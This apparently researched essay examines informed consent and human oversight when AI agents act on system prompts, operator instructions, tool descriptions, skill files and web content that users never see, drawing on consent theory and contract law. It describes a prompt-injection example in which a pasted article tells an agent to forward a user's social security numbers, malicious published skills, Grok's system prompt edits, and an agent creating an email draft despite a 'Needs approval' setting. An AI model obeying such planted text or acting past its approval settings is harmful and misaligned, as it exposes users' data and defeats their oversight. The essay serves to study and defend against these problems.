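# Consent and oversight when AI agents follow instructions their users never see

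## The text an agent reads and its user does not

An AI agent is a system, usually built on a large language model, that carries out tasks by taking actions such as sending messages, editing files or buying things. Part of the text it works from is the user's request. The rest comes from the company that trained the model, the company that built the app, the makers of the tools the agent can call, and whoever wrote the pages and emails it opens. The term *unseen instructions* covers all text that shapes an agent's behaviour and that its user does not normally see, whether or not anyone tried to hide it.

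Companies and lawmakers nonetheless treat the user's agreement as a safeguard. The user accepts terms, switches on a permission or clicks "allow", and the company proceeds as though an informed person had made a decision. Software licences, privacy notices and phone permission dialogs rest on the same assumption, and researchers have studied how people respond to them for decades. How far the assumption holds for agents depends first on which text applied when the user agreed and whether the user could have read it.

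### Booking a trip

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public document on how the company's models should behave, includes a worked example about a business trip. The user wants flights from San Francisco to London for 15 to 18 March, a hotel near Canary Wharf and ground transport, all booked through a saved travel account. Before booking, the agent proposes limits, including a $4,000 budget and a 24-hour deadline, and asks whether to go ahead. Suppose also that the agent runs inside a travel company's app, and that the user has connected a work email account because the meeting times are in a client's invitation. Text from seven sources then affects which flight and hotel the agent picks.

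OpenAI ranks the instructions a model reads in a "chain of command". Root rules come first. They come only from the Model Spec, and nobody can override them. Next are system rules, which only OpenAI can set, then instructions from the *operator*, the company or person who built the app, and then the user's requests. Guidelines come last and are defaults that context alone can override. Web pages, emails and tool results have no authority unless a higher-ranked instruction gives them some. When instructions conflict, the higher-ranked one wins, or the later one if their rank is the same. OpenAI's *our approach to the model spec* gives the example of a user who asks to be roasted, which overrides a low-ranking default against abuse, whereas a hard rule forbids helping a user with a bomb.

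OpenAI rewrote the Spec in October 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two editions and found the hierarchy "fundamentally unchanged", with one exception that affects the trip. The principle that a model should control and communicate side effects, such as spending money or sending email, moved from root level to user level. In the 2025 edition, users *or operators* could explicitly override user-level principles. If that definition still holds, a travel company could relax the side-effects principle in text that its customers never read.

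Applied to the trip, OpenAI's ranking gives the following picture.

| Text | Who writes it | When it can change | Authority | Could the user see it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training-time rules | The model's developer | With a new edition and new training | From highest (root rules) to lowest (guidelines) | Mostly, if the developer publishes them |
| System prompt | The model's developer | At any moment | Above operator and user | Usually not |
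| Operator instructions | The travel company | At any moment | Above the user | Usually not |
| Tool descriptions | Whoever provides the tool | Whenever the provider edits them | That of the message that carries them | Sometimes, in the app's settings |
| Skill or project files | The user, an employer, a vendor or a stranger | Whenever someone edits the file | That of the message that carries them | Usually, by opening the file |
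| Stored memory | The product, from earlier conversations | After any conversation | Evidence of what the user wants | Often, if the product has a page for it |
| Pages and emails | Anyone | Until the agent opens them | None, unless someone delegates it | Yes, except for text hidden in the page |

The training-time rules need not appear in the conversation, because the developer trains the model to follow them. A patient user could learn most of them from the Spec, although OpenAI notes that the public version may not include every detail. Publishing the rules also does not show whether the model follows them. OpenAI admits that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec, and Constantin's *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (2026) reported this again for the October edition. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents tests for measuring the shortfall,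 and GovAI's *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* describes significant gaps in the existing evidence. The order of authority is therefore a goal of training, and users cannot assume the model will always follow it.

A *system prompt* is a set of standing instructions that a developer or deployer gives a model before the user's first message. In the trip example, OpenAI and the travel company both write it, and either can change it without retraining the model. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (Neumann, Pi and Singh, 2026) reproduces edits that xAI made to the prompt of its chatbot Grok on 9, 12 and 15 July 2025. The edits removed and added lines about political incorrectness, humour, and independence from the views of xAI and its owner. What a customer understood about Grok at the start of that week was out of date by the end. OpenAI may also insert system messages that even operators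 do not know about.

In one of OpenAI's examples, an operator that runs a shop instructs its agent not to bring up other stores and to steer customers back to its own products. A travel company could similarly tell its agent to put partner hotels first. OpenAI gives operators broad latitude, reasoning that those who impose overly restrictive rules will be less competitive in an open market. This reasoning works best for rules whose effects customers notice, such as a refusal. Customers who receive a short list of decent hotels near Canary Wharf can't tell that the agent left others out, so they have no reason to take their business elsewhere.

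Agents also read descriptions of their tools. *Stateless MCP has recaptured my interest (and inspired mcp-explorer and datasette-mcp)* (Willison, 2026) describes the Model Context Protocol, which the AI company Anthropic introduced in November 2024, as a standard way to offer new tools to agents. For example, an airline might run a server that lists its tools with a description of each, and the model reads the list and decides which tool to call.

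The wording of tool descriptions, which users rarely open, affects what agents achieve and how they go about it, even when nobody means any harm. *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Tool Descriptions Are Smelly!* (Hassan, 2026) examined 856 tools on 103 servers, using a language model to score the descriptions, and found that 56% did not state the tool's purpose clearly. Filling in the missing parts raised task success by a median of 5.85 percentage points, but it also increased the number of steps agents took by 67% and made performance worse in about one case in six.

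OpenAI gives no authority to what a tool returns, but the list of available tools arrives inside a system or developer message, and an instruction has the same authority as the message that contains it. A tool description written by a third party may therefore carry the operator's authority unless the app marks it as untrusted. The list can also change after the user connects the tool. Under the November 2025 version of the specification, Model Context Protocol (2025), a server can notify the connected software that its tools have changed, but whether the user is told depends on the app.

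*Skill files* are reusable instructions that an agent loads for a kind of task, and they raise the same question of rank. An employer's file on business travel might require economy fares and a particular hotel chain, and its authority would depend on where the app inserts it. Anthropic invented both Skills and the protocol. According to Willison, Skills eclipsed the protocol for a while because an agent with a command line could do most of the same work more flexibly, but he finds the protocol's tools easier to audit and control.

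Memory influences an agent less forcefully, for example through a note that the user dislikes early flights or once complained about a hotel. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that a new subsection of the October 2026 Spec explains how conversations, memories and other context should inform the model's understanding of what people want. Mowshowitz summarises the guidance as saying that the model should adapt to the user's history without overgeneralising, overriding the details of the request or giving away private information, and should work the material in "silently or naturally" where possible. This makes the conversation smoother, but the user may not learn that an old remark ruled out the 7 a.m. flight. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) sensibly cautions that only use in practice can show how well models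 do any of this. Conversely, when a ChatGPT conversation grows too long, the software drops part of it, and the user may not know which of their own instructions the model still has.

An agent booking a trip may read a client's invitation and a dozen travel sites. None of this text has authority by default, but people delegate authority casually. A user who writes "book whatever the client's email suggests" gives some of their own authority to the client, and to anyone else who can send email from the client's account.

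### Confidential, unread and planted text

Users miss these texts for different reasons, which call for different remedies. Neumann and colleagues report that most developers keep their system prompts private, and some instruct the model to decline if a user asks to see them. Other texts are available, but users rarely read them. The Spec is in the public domain, and many skill files are a click away, but a person booking a flight has little reason to open either. Outsiders plant a third kind of text to redirect the agent. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks for help with an email and pastes in an article on productivity. The article ends in a postscript, visible on the user's screen, with an instruction to search the user's mail for "SSN" (social security number) and forward any matches to a stranger.

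Publishing prompts would let users read text that is now confidential. It would not get them to read text they already ignore, or stop an attacker from writing a new postscript.

Companies have legitimate reasons to keep prompts secret. Neumann and colleagues list preventing prompt injection (attacks that smuggle instructions into a model's input), protecting proprietary methods, keeping guardrails consistent, and stopping users from finding and circumventing safety mechanisms. These are good reasons to withhold the exact wording of a safeguard, but weaker reasons to hide that a travel app favours certain hotels, since knowing this would help some customers and be of little use to an attacker. Online communities also extract prompts and circulate collections of them, so the secrecy works best against ordinary customers who never try to find them.

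OpenAI promises further transparency when it significantly adapts a model's behaviour in its consumer products, for instance through system messages. It encourages operators to follow the same principle but does not require it. GovAI leaves open whether deployers should publish their own specifications, with evidence that their models follow them.

### What the user agrees to

The traveller is asked to agree at three points. The product's *terms* are the contract that comes with the account and covers every later task. A *standing rule* permits a whole class of actions in advance, such as reading email. An *approval prompt* lets the user allow or refuse one action, such as paying for this flight.

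In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) tested the permission settings of five commercial agents from Anthropic and OpenAI in May and June 2026, connecting the chatbots to a test Gmail account. Anthropic's chatbot Claude offered "Always allow", "Blocked" and "Needs approval" for each permission. ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode asked about every action that fell under a permission, and users could not approve actions in advance. ChatGPT's agent mode, which operates a remote browser, had no such settings and accessed Gmail freely. Even with "Needs approval" selected, Claude created an email draft without asking, and the browser's log showed that the request was tagged as needing no approval. The researchers reproduced this at least three times in June and July.

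None of these forms of agreement normally shows the user the unseen instructions, and much of the reason is timing. The user accepts the terms before the travel company has written next month's prompt, and the standing rule about email also covers messages that nobody has sent yet. Only the approval prompt comes after the agent has read everything, and it typically shows the proposed action (this flight, this price) without the text that led the agent to it. Even a careful design can omit that text. OpenAI recommended in 2025 that apps record the agreed scope of a task in a form with fields for allowed tools, latest time, maximum cost, constraints on tools and additional details. Someone could paste the operator's instructions under "additional details", but the form has no specific field for them. The Model Context Protocol similarly advises apps to make clear which tools the model can use,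 to signal when it uses one, and to ask for confirmation. A user can see which tools are available and when they are used without ever seeing their descriptions.

*Informed consent is* permission that a person gives voluntarily while understanding what they permit, though philosophers disagree about how much understanding that requires. *Human oversight* is a person's ability to understand what a system is doing and to change or stop it in time. Unlike consent, which happens at one moment, oversight has to last as long as the task.

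The Model Context Protocol's documents cover both consent and oversight, but their wording on consent is stronger. One of the key principles in Model Context Protocol (2025) is that users must explicitly consent to, and understand, access to their data. On oversight, the specification states that a human able to refuse tool calls "should" always be in the loop. In technical standards, "should" marks a recommendation, and the protocol requires no particular interface for carrying it out.

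If the traveller reads the London plan carefully, understands it and clicks yes, the click can fairly count as informed consent to spending up to $4,000. But over the next 24 hours, perhaps while the traveller is asleep, the agent opens hotel pages, new emails and tool results that the traveller has not seen. Clicking yes doesn't let the traveller see any of this or stop a booking before the money is spent. Companies can also record a click as consent when the user has read nothing, and that user has neither an understanding of the plan nor control over the agent.

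How a company sets up an agent strongly affects whether anyone can intervene. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) sorts 695 documented incidents into 12 kinds of failure. All 12 occurred both when users took part at each step and when the agent took the lead. What people could know, see, stop and undo varied with how much the agent did between points of user involvement. Because incident databases collect what journalists and others happen to report, these cases show what kinds of failure occur but not how often. More frequent approval prompts would shorten the gaps between points of user involvement, but OpenAI acknowledges that repeatedly confirming trivial actions could get users into the habit of confirming everything.

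## Theories of valid consent and of why people skip the text

A traveller lets an agent book a trip to London and clicks to agree without reading anything. Two accounts of consent from medical ethics and one from contract law give different answers about whether that click counts as consent.

### Consent without reading

In *The Concepts of Informed Consent and Competence*, a chapter of their history of informed consent, Faden and Beauchamp (1986) distinguish two meanings of the phrase. One is *autonomous authorization*, in which a person who substantially understands a proposal, and whom nobody else substantially controls, intentionally authorises someone to carry it out. The other is *effective consent*, which is whatever satisfies an institution's rules. Either can occur without the other. In one of their examples, a 19-year-old thinks carefully and agrees to give her twin a kidney, but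 her consent is not effective because the age of consent to surgery in her state is 21. Conversely, a North Carolina statute made a signed form valid if a reasonable person would have understood it, even if the patient did not.

Autonomous authorisation requires a person to understand what they are authorising, which they can do without reading the text. A physician who needs an operation may already know enough to consent without hearing an explanation. Authorisation can also be broad, as when a patient leaves every medical decision to the doctor. The person must still understand that they are taking on responsibility and giving someone else the authority to act. A traveller who knows that travel apps favour their partners, and who tells the agent to book anything suitable under $4,000, can authorise the booking without opening any files. A traveller who believes the app compares all hotels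 impartially misunderstands what they are authorising, even if they click "I agree".

Standing rules are harder to defend on this account. *TwiC or treat?* discusses medical studies that tell patients in advance that they may be enrolled in unspecified future trials and let them refuse at the start. It argues that these patients have not given autonomous authorization, even if they have agreed to each intervention and each use of their data. A user who selects "always allow" for email also agrees in advance to actions that nobody has yet specified.

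Faden and Beauchamp judge consent rules partly by their "false positives", agreements that satisfy the rules even though the person did not autonomously authorise anything. An app that logs every click as consent does badly by that measure if few of its users understand what they are permitting. Faden and Beauchamp confined their account to medicine and research, but granted that someone could extend it to everyday acts such as "hiring an agent". Even within clinical research, *The Fair Transaction Model of Informed Consent* (2011) challenges autonomous authorisation as the test of valid consent.

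The philosophers Neil Manson and Onora O'Neill start instead from the obligations that people already owe one another. Lerner's review *Neil C. Manson and Onora O'Neill* (2008) explains that they see consent as waiving one of these obligations for a particular purpose. Patients who agree to surgery waive the surgeon's duty not to cut them. The standard of consent varies with the obligation, so open-heart surgery requires a higher standard than taking a pulse.

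O'Neill (2001) argues in *Informed Consent and Genetic Information* that people consent to a proposal under some description, and that their consent does not automatically extend to its implications, consequences or finer details. Someone who agrees to a genetic test without understanding what a positive result would mean has not consented to receiving the bad news. O'Neill also warns against treating silence as tacit consent, since people may say nothing because they have not noticed what is happening or fear the consequences of objecting.

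On this view, a traveller who connects a work email account so that the agent can find meeting times waives a claim to keep those messages from the agent, for that purpose. The traveller can do this without reading the system prompt, but the operator cannot use the prompt to widen the waiver, for example by telling the agent to collect clients' addresses for marketing. It is hard to decide which description the user agreed to, because a permission labelled "access Gmail" could cover finding one invitation or searching ten years of mail. Lerner complains that Manson and O'Neill's book has almost no case studies, and readers would need them for examples like this.

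Dougherty (2020), in *Informed Consent, Disclosure, and Understanding*, places part of the responsibility on whoever asks for consent. If a physician neglects a duty to help a patient decide, and that neglect explains the patient's choice, the physician cannot use the choice to justify the treatment. In Dougherty's example, a patient who is unwilling to become sterile signs a consent form for prostate removal because the physician failed to mention that the operation causes sterility. The signature does not give the physician permission to operate. Similarly, a travel company that had a duty to disclose its preference for partner hotels, and hid it, would be unable to rely on the consent of a customer who would otherwise have gone elsewhere. If the customer would have booked anyway, the company may still have been negligent, but this principle would not invalidate the consent.

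Contract lawyers face the problem on a larger scale, because courts routinely enforce agreements that hardly anyone reads. In 1960, the American legal scholar Karl Llewellyn proposed that customers assent to the few "dickered" (bargained) terms and to the broad type of transaction. They also give what he called *blanket assent* to any other terms that are "not unreasonable or indecent" and leave the reasonable meaning of the bargained terms intact. He conceded that they do not assent to the particular clauses in the small print. *Mutual Assent, Normative Degradation, and Mass Market Standard Form Contracts* (Feldman, 2014) quotes the passage.

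The traveller's dickered terms are the dates, the budget and a hotel near Canary Wharf. Blanket assent would cover many operator instructions that the traveller never reads, such as those on tone or topics to avoid. It would probably also cover an instruction to list a partner first among similar hotels there, but not one that sent the traveller to a partner hotel at Heathrow. Llewellyn's account is the most convenient of the three for companies because it requires so little of the customer. Even on his account, though, blanket assent would not cover an instruction to forward the customer's social security number to a stranger.

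Feldman found only two American jurisdictions that appear to have adopted the theory, and says it has mainly contributed to the doctrine that lets courts refuse to enforce unconscionable terms. The law professor Margaret Jane Radin, whose book Feldman criticises, thinks the theory helped to turn consent into a fiction. Agents make the theory harder to apply in practice. A judge can decide whether a licence term is unreasonable by reading it, but can't do the same for a system prompt unless someone produces the version the agent was using on the day of the booking.

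### The cost of reading

Economists explain why people skip text they could open by comparing costs with benefits. Reading pays only if

*p* × *L* × *a* > *c*

Here *p* is the chance that the text contains a bad term that ends up affecting the person, *L* is the loss the term would cause, *a* is the chance that reading would let the person avoid the loss, and *c* is the cost of reading.

People's explanations for not reading fit this formula fairly well. Plaut and Bartlett (2011), in *Blind Consent?*, asked 182 American undergraduates about the agreements that websites show above an "I agree" button. The common reasons for not reading were that the agreements are too long (a high *c*), that they are all the same and vendors are generally reputable (a low *p*), that they are unimportant or irrelevant (a low *p* or *L*), and that users have no choice but to accept (a low *a*). Some of these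 may be excuses that students came up with afterwards. Plaut and Bartlett nonetheless take their findings as evidence against a common view among legal scholars that people don't read mainly because of their cognitive limits.

McDonald and Cranor produced the best-known estimate of what it would cost Americans to read privacy policies, in 2008. ABA Journal's *Want to Actually Read Online Privacy Policies?* reports that an average policy on 75 top websites ran to about 2,500 words, or ten minutes' reading, and that the average American visited an estimated 1,462 websites a year. Reading all the policies would take 244 hours a year, or 40 minutes a day. McDonald and Cranor valued an hour of leisure at a quarter of average hourly pay and an hour at work at twice the wage, which gave a national cost of about $781 billion. Adding the time customers would need to compare sites for better terms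 would bring the total well above the value of the online advertising market.

The table below applies the formula to a software licence and the London trip. The inputs are assumptions chosen to show the arithmetic. With average pay at $30 an hour, McDonald and Cranor's method values leisure at $7.50 an hour and working time at $60. The licence is 2,500 words long, and the agent's operator instructions, tool descriptions and skill files total 10,000 words. The chance of a bad term is set higher for the agent because its instructions affect every booking, whereas many licence terms matter only if something goes wrong. The assumed loss on the trip is a tenth of the $4,000 budget.

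| | Software licence | Agent's instructions, if readable | Agent's instructions, if confidential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that a bad term applies (*p*) | 1 in 500 | 1 in 50 | 1 in 50 |
| Loss (*L*) | $200 | $400 | $400 |
| Chance that reading avoids the loss (*a*) | 1 in 2 | 1 in 2 | None |
| Expected benefit of reading | $0.20 | $4 | $0 |
| Cost of reading in leisure time (*c*) | $1.25 | $5 | Not possible |
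| Cost of reading at work (*c*) | $10 | $40 | Not possible |

On these numbers, the licence isn't worth reading, even on a free evening. Whether to read the agent's instructions is a closer call. If the same text governs two trips, the expected benefit rises to $8, enough to justify reading it on a free evening. But if the operator rewrites the prompt after the first trip, the traveller has to spend another 40 minutes reading it.

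The assumed value of *a* is also generous. Someone who reads an instruction to "prefer partner properties where suitable" does not learn how much more the partner hotels cost. If reading helps only one time in ten, its expected benefit per trip falls to 80 cents.

When the text is confidential, *a* is zero, so raising *p* or *L* makes no difference. A traveller with a one-in-two chance of losing the whole $4,000 still gains nothing from being willing to read. The model explains why people choose not to read licences, but it can't explain the traveller's ignorance of a secret prompt as a choice.

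### When a few people read for everyone

Reading contract terms may greatly benefit customers as a whole even when it is not worth one customer's time. Alan Schwartz and Louis Wilde argued in 1979 that a minority of careful readers can push sellers to offer better terms to everyone. A seller who cannot tell readers from non-readers has to offer both the same terms, and may lose too many sales if those terms are harsh. *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?* (Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen, 2009) describes how scholars and courts have used this *informed-minority* argument against regulation. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg*, for instance, Judge Frank Easterbrook enforced a software licence on the ground that competition among vendors protects consumers.

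A simplified calculation shows how many customers must read the terms for the argument to hold. Suppose a seller has 300 customers and earns $20 from each. A harsh term would bring in another $10 per customer, but everyone who read it would leave. If 100 customers read it, the seller earns $6,000 with or without the term (200 × $30 or 300 × $20), so the seller gains nothing by adding it when at least a third of customers read. Schwartz and Wilde's own numerical example, which concerned prices, also used a third of consumers. If only two customers in a thousand read, the upper figure Bakos and colleagues measured among software shoppers, the seller profits from a harsh term that brings in more than about four cents per customer.

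Bakos and colleagues made a more realistic estimate for one term that favours buyers, maintenance and support. Sellers would be better off losing everyone who reads the terms than offering this support, and this would probably be true even with ten to a hundred times as many readers. The finding concerns software sold online and does not show that the terms were unfair, because a company may also behave well to protect its reputation.

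The people who read terms carefully do not have to be customers. Plaut and Bartlett describe a change to Facebook's terms that let the company keep its licence over users' posts after they were deleted. Users seemed not to notice until a consumer protection blog publicised the change. More than 38,000 people then joined a protest group, and the Federal Trade Commission investigated. One blogger achieved more than thousands of users reading separately could have, but needed access to the text to do it.

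If a travel company keeps its operator instructions secret, no users read them, and it is worth the company's while to include any term that earns money. The argument also assumes that everyone gets the same terms, which may not be true of agents. A licence is normally the same for every buyer, but an operator can give an agent different instructions for different users, and could treat likely critics better than everyone else.

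Outsiders can still check in some ways. They can extract a prompt, although they may get an old version or one written for somebody else. They can also request the same London trip many times and compare the hotels the agent recommends. That would expose a strong preference for partner hotels, though not an instruction that takes effect only in rare situations. Reputation similarly works best when customers can recognise a bad result.

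### Short notices and missing details

A published summary, as a compromise between secrecy and 10,000 words of instructions, faces what the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum calls the *transparency paradox*. People will not read a notice that includes everything important, but one short enough to read leaves out details that matter. *A Contextual Approach to Privacy Online* (Nissenbaum, 2011) argues that even clearer policies would rely on the mistaken assumption that people can understand every relevant fact when they agree. Nissenbaum would put more weight on substantive rules about which uses of information are acceptable in a given setting. O'Neill reaches a similar view from medicine, where patients already receive more fine print than they have time to read.

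Anyone summarising an agent's instructions has to leave out some details before knowing which will matter. The line "we may use your email to personalise your trip" could be accurate but omit that the agent will treat a client's suggestion as a booking instruction. Whether this omission matters depends on emails the user may not have received yet.

Nissenbaum's paradox is a weaker objection to a notice that serves a single decision than to one that has to prepare people for every later use of their data. The six words "This app lists partner hotels first" give a traveller most of what they would want to know when choosing a hotel. They leave out how strong the preference is, but the traveller can check another site.

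Confidentiality also prevents anyone outside the company from checking the summary against the original prompt, whereas a journalist or a rival can read a licence and find a clause that its summary left out. The customer therefore has to trust the company both to have written acceptable instructions and to have described them fairly.

### How unseen instructions differ from a licence

Research on licences applies only partly to agents, because unseen instructions differ from licences in how available they are, how they change, who writes them and how quickly they take effect.

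Agreement is a weaker safeguard for agents than for licences because the text is less available. A licence is usually one click away, so a worried user can read it and a critic can publicise it, but neither can do this with a confidential prompt. Skill files that users can open are more like licences, so the research on ignored text applies to them more directly.

Changes during use weaken the safeguard further. Companies also revise licences, as Facebook did, but an agent's instructions can change between two requests or during a task, so consent to yesterday's text may cover only part of what guides the agent today. This flexibility has some benefit for customers, because a company that discovers a harmful instruction can remove it within minutes.

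Having several authors write an agent's instructions can both weaken and strengthen the user's protection. A licence normally comes from one company, which has a reputation to lose and which a customer can sue. Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues (2026), in *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI*, report on a workshop of thirty experts and warn that the number of contributors to an agent makes it harder to establish who controlled a decision. Two texts that are harmless separately may also cause problems together, for example when an operator instructs the agent to be quick and a tool description lists confirmation as optional. But a developer can forbid operators to do certain things to users, which protects users only to the extent that the model obeys the developer. Licences have no comparable second author writing on the customer's behalf.

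Immediate action has the most mixed effect. A clause limiting liability may never matter, and if it does, a court can decline to enforce it. An agent can act on an instruction within seconds, and a court cannot reverse some actions, such as sending an email, so a mistaken approval does more harm. But immediate action also gives the user a concrete decision. Whether to pay £640 for a hotel is far easier to judge than a clause about disputes that might arise in three years. Research on licences may therefore be too pessimistic about well-placed approval prompts and too optimistic about agreement to an agent's terms.

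### What effective oversight requires

An agent keeps acting after the user has agreed, so the user also needs to be able to step in. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) derive four conditions from the aim of reducing risk, and argue that a person oversees a system effectively if and only if they meet all four.

*Causal power* is the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. Someone overseeing a factory robot might need a stop button, while a committee using AI to assess university applications might only need to be able to disregard the AI's recommendations. Sterz and colleagues do not count "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work, as causal power. Claude's "Needs approval" setting was a pseudo-option for email drafts in Michael and Roesner's tests.

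*Epistemic access* is sufficient knowledge of the situation, including what the system is doing, what could go wrong and what an intervention would achieve. Sterz and colleagues do not require perfect knowledge. A traveller who sees a price of $4,500 can stop the booking without having read any of the agent's instructions. But the traveller cannot notice that the agent has passed over a better hotel without knowing about either that hotel or the partner preference. The same approval prompt can therefore work against some risks and fail against others. Jenkins and colleagues add that a supervisor may see only the final output when the important event happened earlier, in a tool call whose logs belong to another company.

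*Self-control* is the ability to choose a course of action and carry it out, which includes being able to keep paying attention. Sterz and colleagues give the example of someone who supervises a fleet of self-driving vehicles in a job so dull that any normal person's mind would wander. A traveller who is asleep during a 24-hour booking window has no self-control in this sense, and one facing the fortieth approval prompt of the day may have little more.

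A person has *fitting intentions* if they want to reduce the risk. Travellers spending their own money generally do, but an employee may care more about finishing the booking than about the employer's budget or the privacy of a client's emails. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) suggests that designers cannot rule out bad intentions but may encourage good ones by making oversight more satisfying.

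Sterz and colleagues developed these conditions with high-risk systems and assigned supervisors in mind, and they present their account as one of several possible. A customer booking a hotel has no training in oversight and did not ask to do it. Sterz and colleagues also argue that causal power, epistemic access and self-control are together sufficient for moral responsibility. People's own sense of responsibility seems to vary with at least the first two. *Don't blame me* (2026) describes an experiment involving a drone crash in which participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash, than participants who had one. If the same holds for agents, users who can only click "allow" may feel little responsibility for what follows, even though the company has recorded the decision as theirs.

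## What content studies and incidents show about the unseen text

A traveller can't open the travel company's prompt, but researchers have collected enough prompts, instruction files and skill files from elsewhere to describe what such text usually contains. Most of it is mundane. Users, journalists and security teams have also documented cases in which a few unseen lines changed, or seemed to change, what a chatbot told the public. Sometimes they found the lines by reading the text, but more often they noticed strange behaviour first and then looked for the text.

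### What system prompts contain

Neumann and colleagues collected 1,309 system prompts in July 2025. Only 32 came from official sources: Anthropic, xAI, Microsoft's Azure templates and code from the US Department of Veterans Affairs. The other 1,277 came from popular collections on GitHub. Of these, 1,107 were instructions for single-purpose custom chatbots, such as one that teaches German to beginners. The remaining 170 were for general-purpose products, and people had extracted many of them from systems whose makers keep the text secret.

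The researchers read 41 of the prompts line by line, then used a language model to look for themes in the whole collection. They identified seven topics: the AI's role and identity, its capabilities and expertise, its communication style, safety and legal compliance, the technical setting, including available tools, values and principles, and response quality. General and single-purpose prompts both covered all seven, but single-purpose prompts devoted more of their text to the AI's role, and general prompts were about twice as likely to cover the technical setting. Anthropic's prompts averaged 11,714 characters, or roughly 2,000 words. A user could read a prompt of that length in eight minutes at the speed McDonald and Cranor assumed for privacy policies.

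The taxonomy sorts instructions by subject, not by whose interests they serve. An instruction to list partner hotels first might count as "response quality", along with an instruction to answer thoroughly, so the topic counts can't show how often operators favour themselves. Neumann and colleagues call their collection indicative rather than exhaustive, and it can't include prompts that companies have kept secret.

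Reading a complete prompt may not reveal its effects. An earlier study by Neumann and other co-authors examined whether models treat people differently when a fact about them, such as their age, appears in the system prompt rather than in the user's message. Neumann and colleagues cite it as evidence that information about the user in a system prompt can introduce bias. A 70-year-old customer who found the line "the user is 70 years old" in a travel app's prompt would see an accurate statement and have no reason to object.

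### Instruction files and skill files

Programmers who use coding agents often keep a file of standing instructions in the project's folder. Chatlatanagulchai, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Agent READMEs*, studied 2,303 of these files from 1,925 public projects. The median file had 535 words for GitHub Copilot, 485 for Anthropic's Claude Code and about 336 for OpenAI's Codex. Most people could read that in a couple of minutes, so lack of time is a weaker excuse for not reading these files than for not reading licences.

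The files scored badly for readability on a standard formula:

Reading ease = 206.8 − 1.015 × (words per sentence) − 84.6 × (syllables per word)

The files' median readability scores were 42 for Claude Code, 44 for Copilot and 51 for Codex. Scores between 30 and 50 correspond to college-level text. The formula suits continuous prose better than headings and commands, and it can count a list without full stops as one very long sentence, so a programmer may find the files easier to read than their scores suggest.

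About three-quarters of the files covered testing, but only 14.8% covered security. A careful reader would therefore more often find no security instructions than bad ones, and noticing what a file leaves out takes some expertise.

Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues found that developers revise the files in short bursts, mostly through small additions. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (2026), a summary of research in this area, reports that the files keep growing because people rarely delete old instructions. Some of the text is therefore out of date, a problem that Treude and Baltes, whom the paper cites, call "context rot". The paper also cites an experiment by McMillan in which agents followed their instructions less closely as a session went on. Someone who has read the file may have a poor idea of what is guiding the agent later that day.

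Skill files carry a further risk because strangers publish them for anyone to install. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) reports that an automated scan of 31,132 skills found potentially dangerous patterns in 26.1% of them. In a check of 200 skills, 86.7% of those the scanner flagged were risky, and it caught 82.5% of the risky ones. If these rates hold for the whole collection, about 27% of the skills are risky (26.1 × 0.867 ÷ 0.825).

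Most of these skills looked careless rather than hostile. Only 5.2% of all skills had high-severity signs that suggested malice, and *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026) argues that scanning for patterns cannot separate malice from mistakes or confirm that suspicious code ever runs. *SKILLLITE* (2026) reports that researchers who confirmed malice from behaviour found far less of it, in 157 of 98,380 skills (0.16%). It also cites a Cisco report that attackers had planted more than 800 malicious skills in one registry, ClawHub, making up about a fifth of its total.

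These figures differ by a factor of more than a hundred, partly because the researchers counted different things in different places. *Beyond Maliciousness* (2026) separates the intent behind a skill from the power it gives an agent. A skill for booking flights may need access to a payment card, which makes it risky even if its author is honest. Risk also depends on the setting. The paper cites a study of 473 popular skills, most of which could carry out a malicious action under some configuration, but the researchers had searched for such configurations.

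These percentages don't measure how many users were harmed, since a malicious skill that nobody installs does no damage and one popular skill could affect thousands of people. Most of the studies also examined each skill at only one point in time. *How Agent Skills Evolve* (2026) points out this gap and reconstructs skills' histories from their recorded edits. A user who inspects a skill before installing it has checked only that version.

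### Grok's prompt edits in 2025

Grok is the best-documented case of a company repeatedly editing a system prompt. The chatbot answers questions publicly on the social network X, and xAI began publishing its prompts on GitHub in May 2025. Neumann and colleagues quote the later edits from that public history. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, and Fortune's *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee* (2025) cover the earlier ones, and *Groks instructies* reproduces xAI's statement about the night of 7 July.

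| Date (2025) | Edit | Effect | How people noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | An employee tells Grok to ignore sources that accuse Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation | Grok avoids naming Musk as a spreader of misinformation | Users found the instruction itself |
| 14 May | Someone bypasses xAI's review and adds an instruction on a political topic | Grok raises "white genocide" in South Africa in replies about baseball and taxes | Users saw the replies |
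| 6–7 July | xAI tells Grok to assume that media viewpoints are biased and not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims | Users report a shift to the right | Users saw the answers, and others read the published edit |
| 7 July, 11 p.m. Pacific time | A code update adds a set of old instructions | Grok posts antisemitic comments and praises Hitler | Users and xAI saw the posts |
| 9 and 12 July | xAI deletes the "politically incorrect" line, then adds a similar one | No separate report | Anyone could read the public history |
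| 15 July | xAI deletes lines on dry humour and vulgarity and requires "independent analysis" | Meant to stop Grok from adopting Musk's views | Users had seen Grok search for them |

The February incident is the clearest case of users getting an instruction removed by reading the prompt. xAI had left Grok's prompt open to users, several of them pointed out the instruction, and the company removed it. In May, Grok's replies were so out of place that anyone could tell something was wrong without seeing the prompt. Neowin's *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts* reports that xAI then published the prompts and tightened its review of changes to them.

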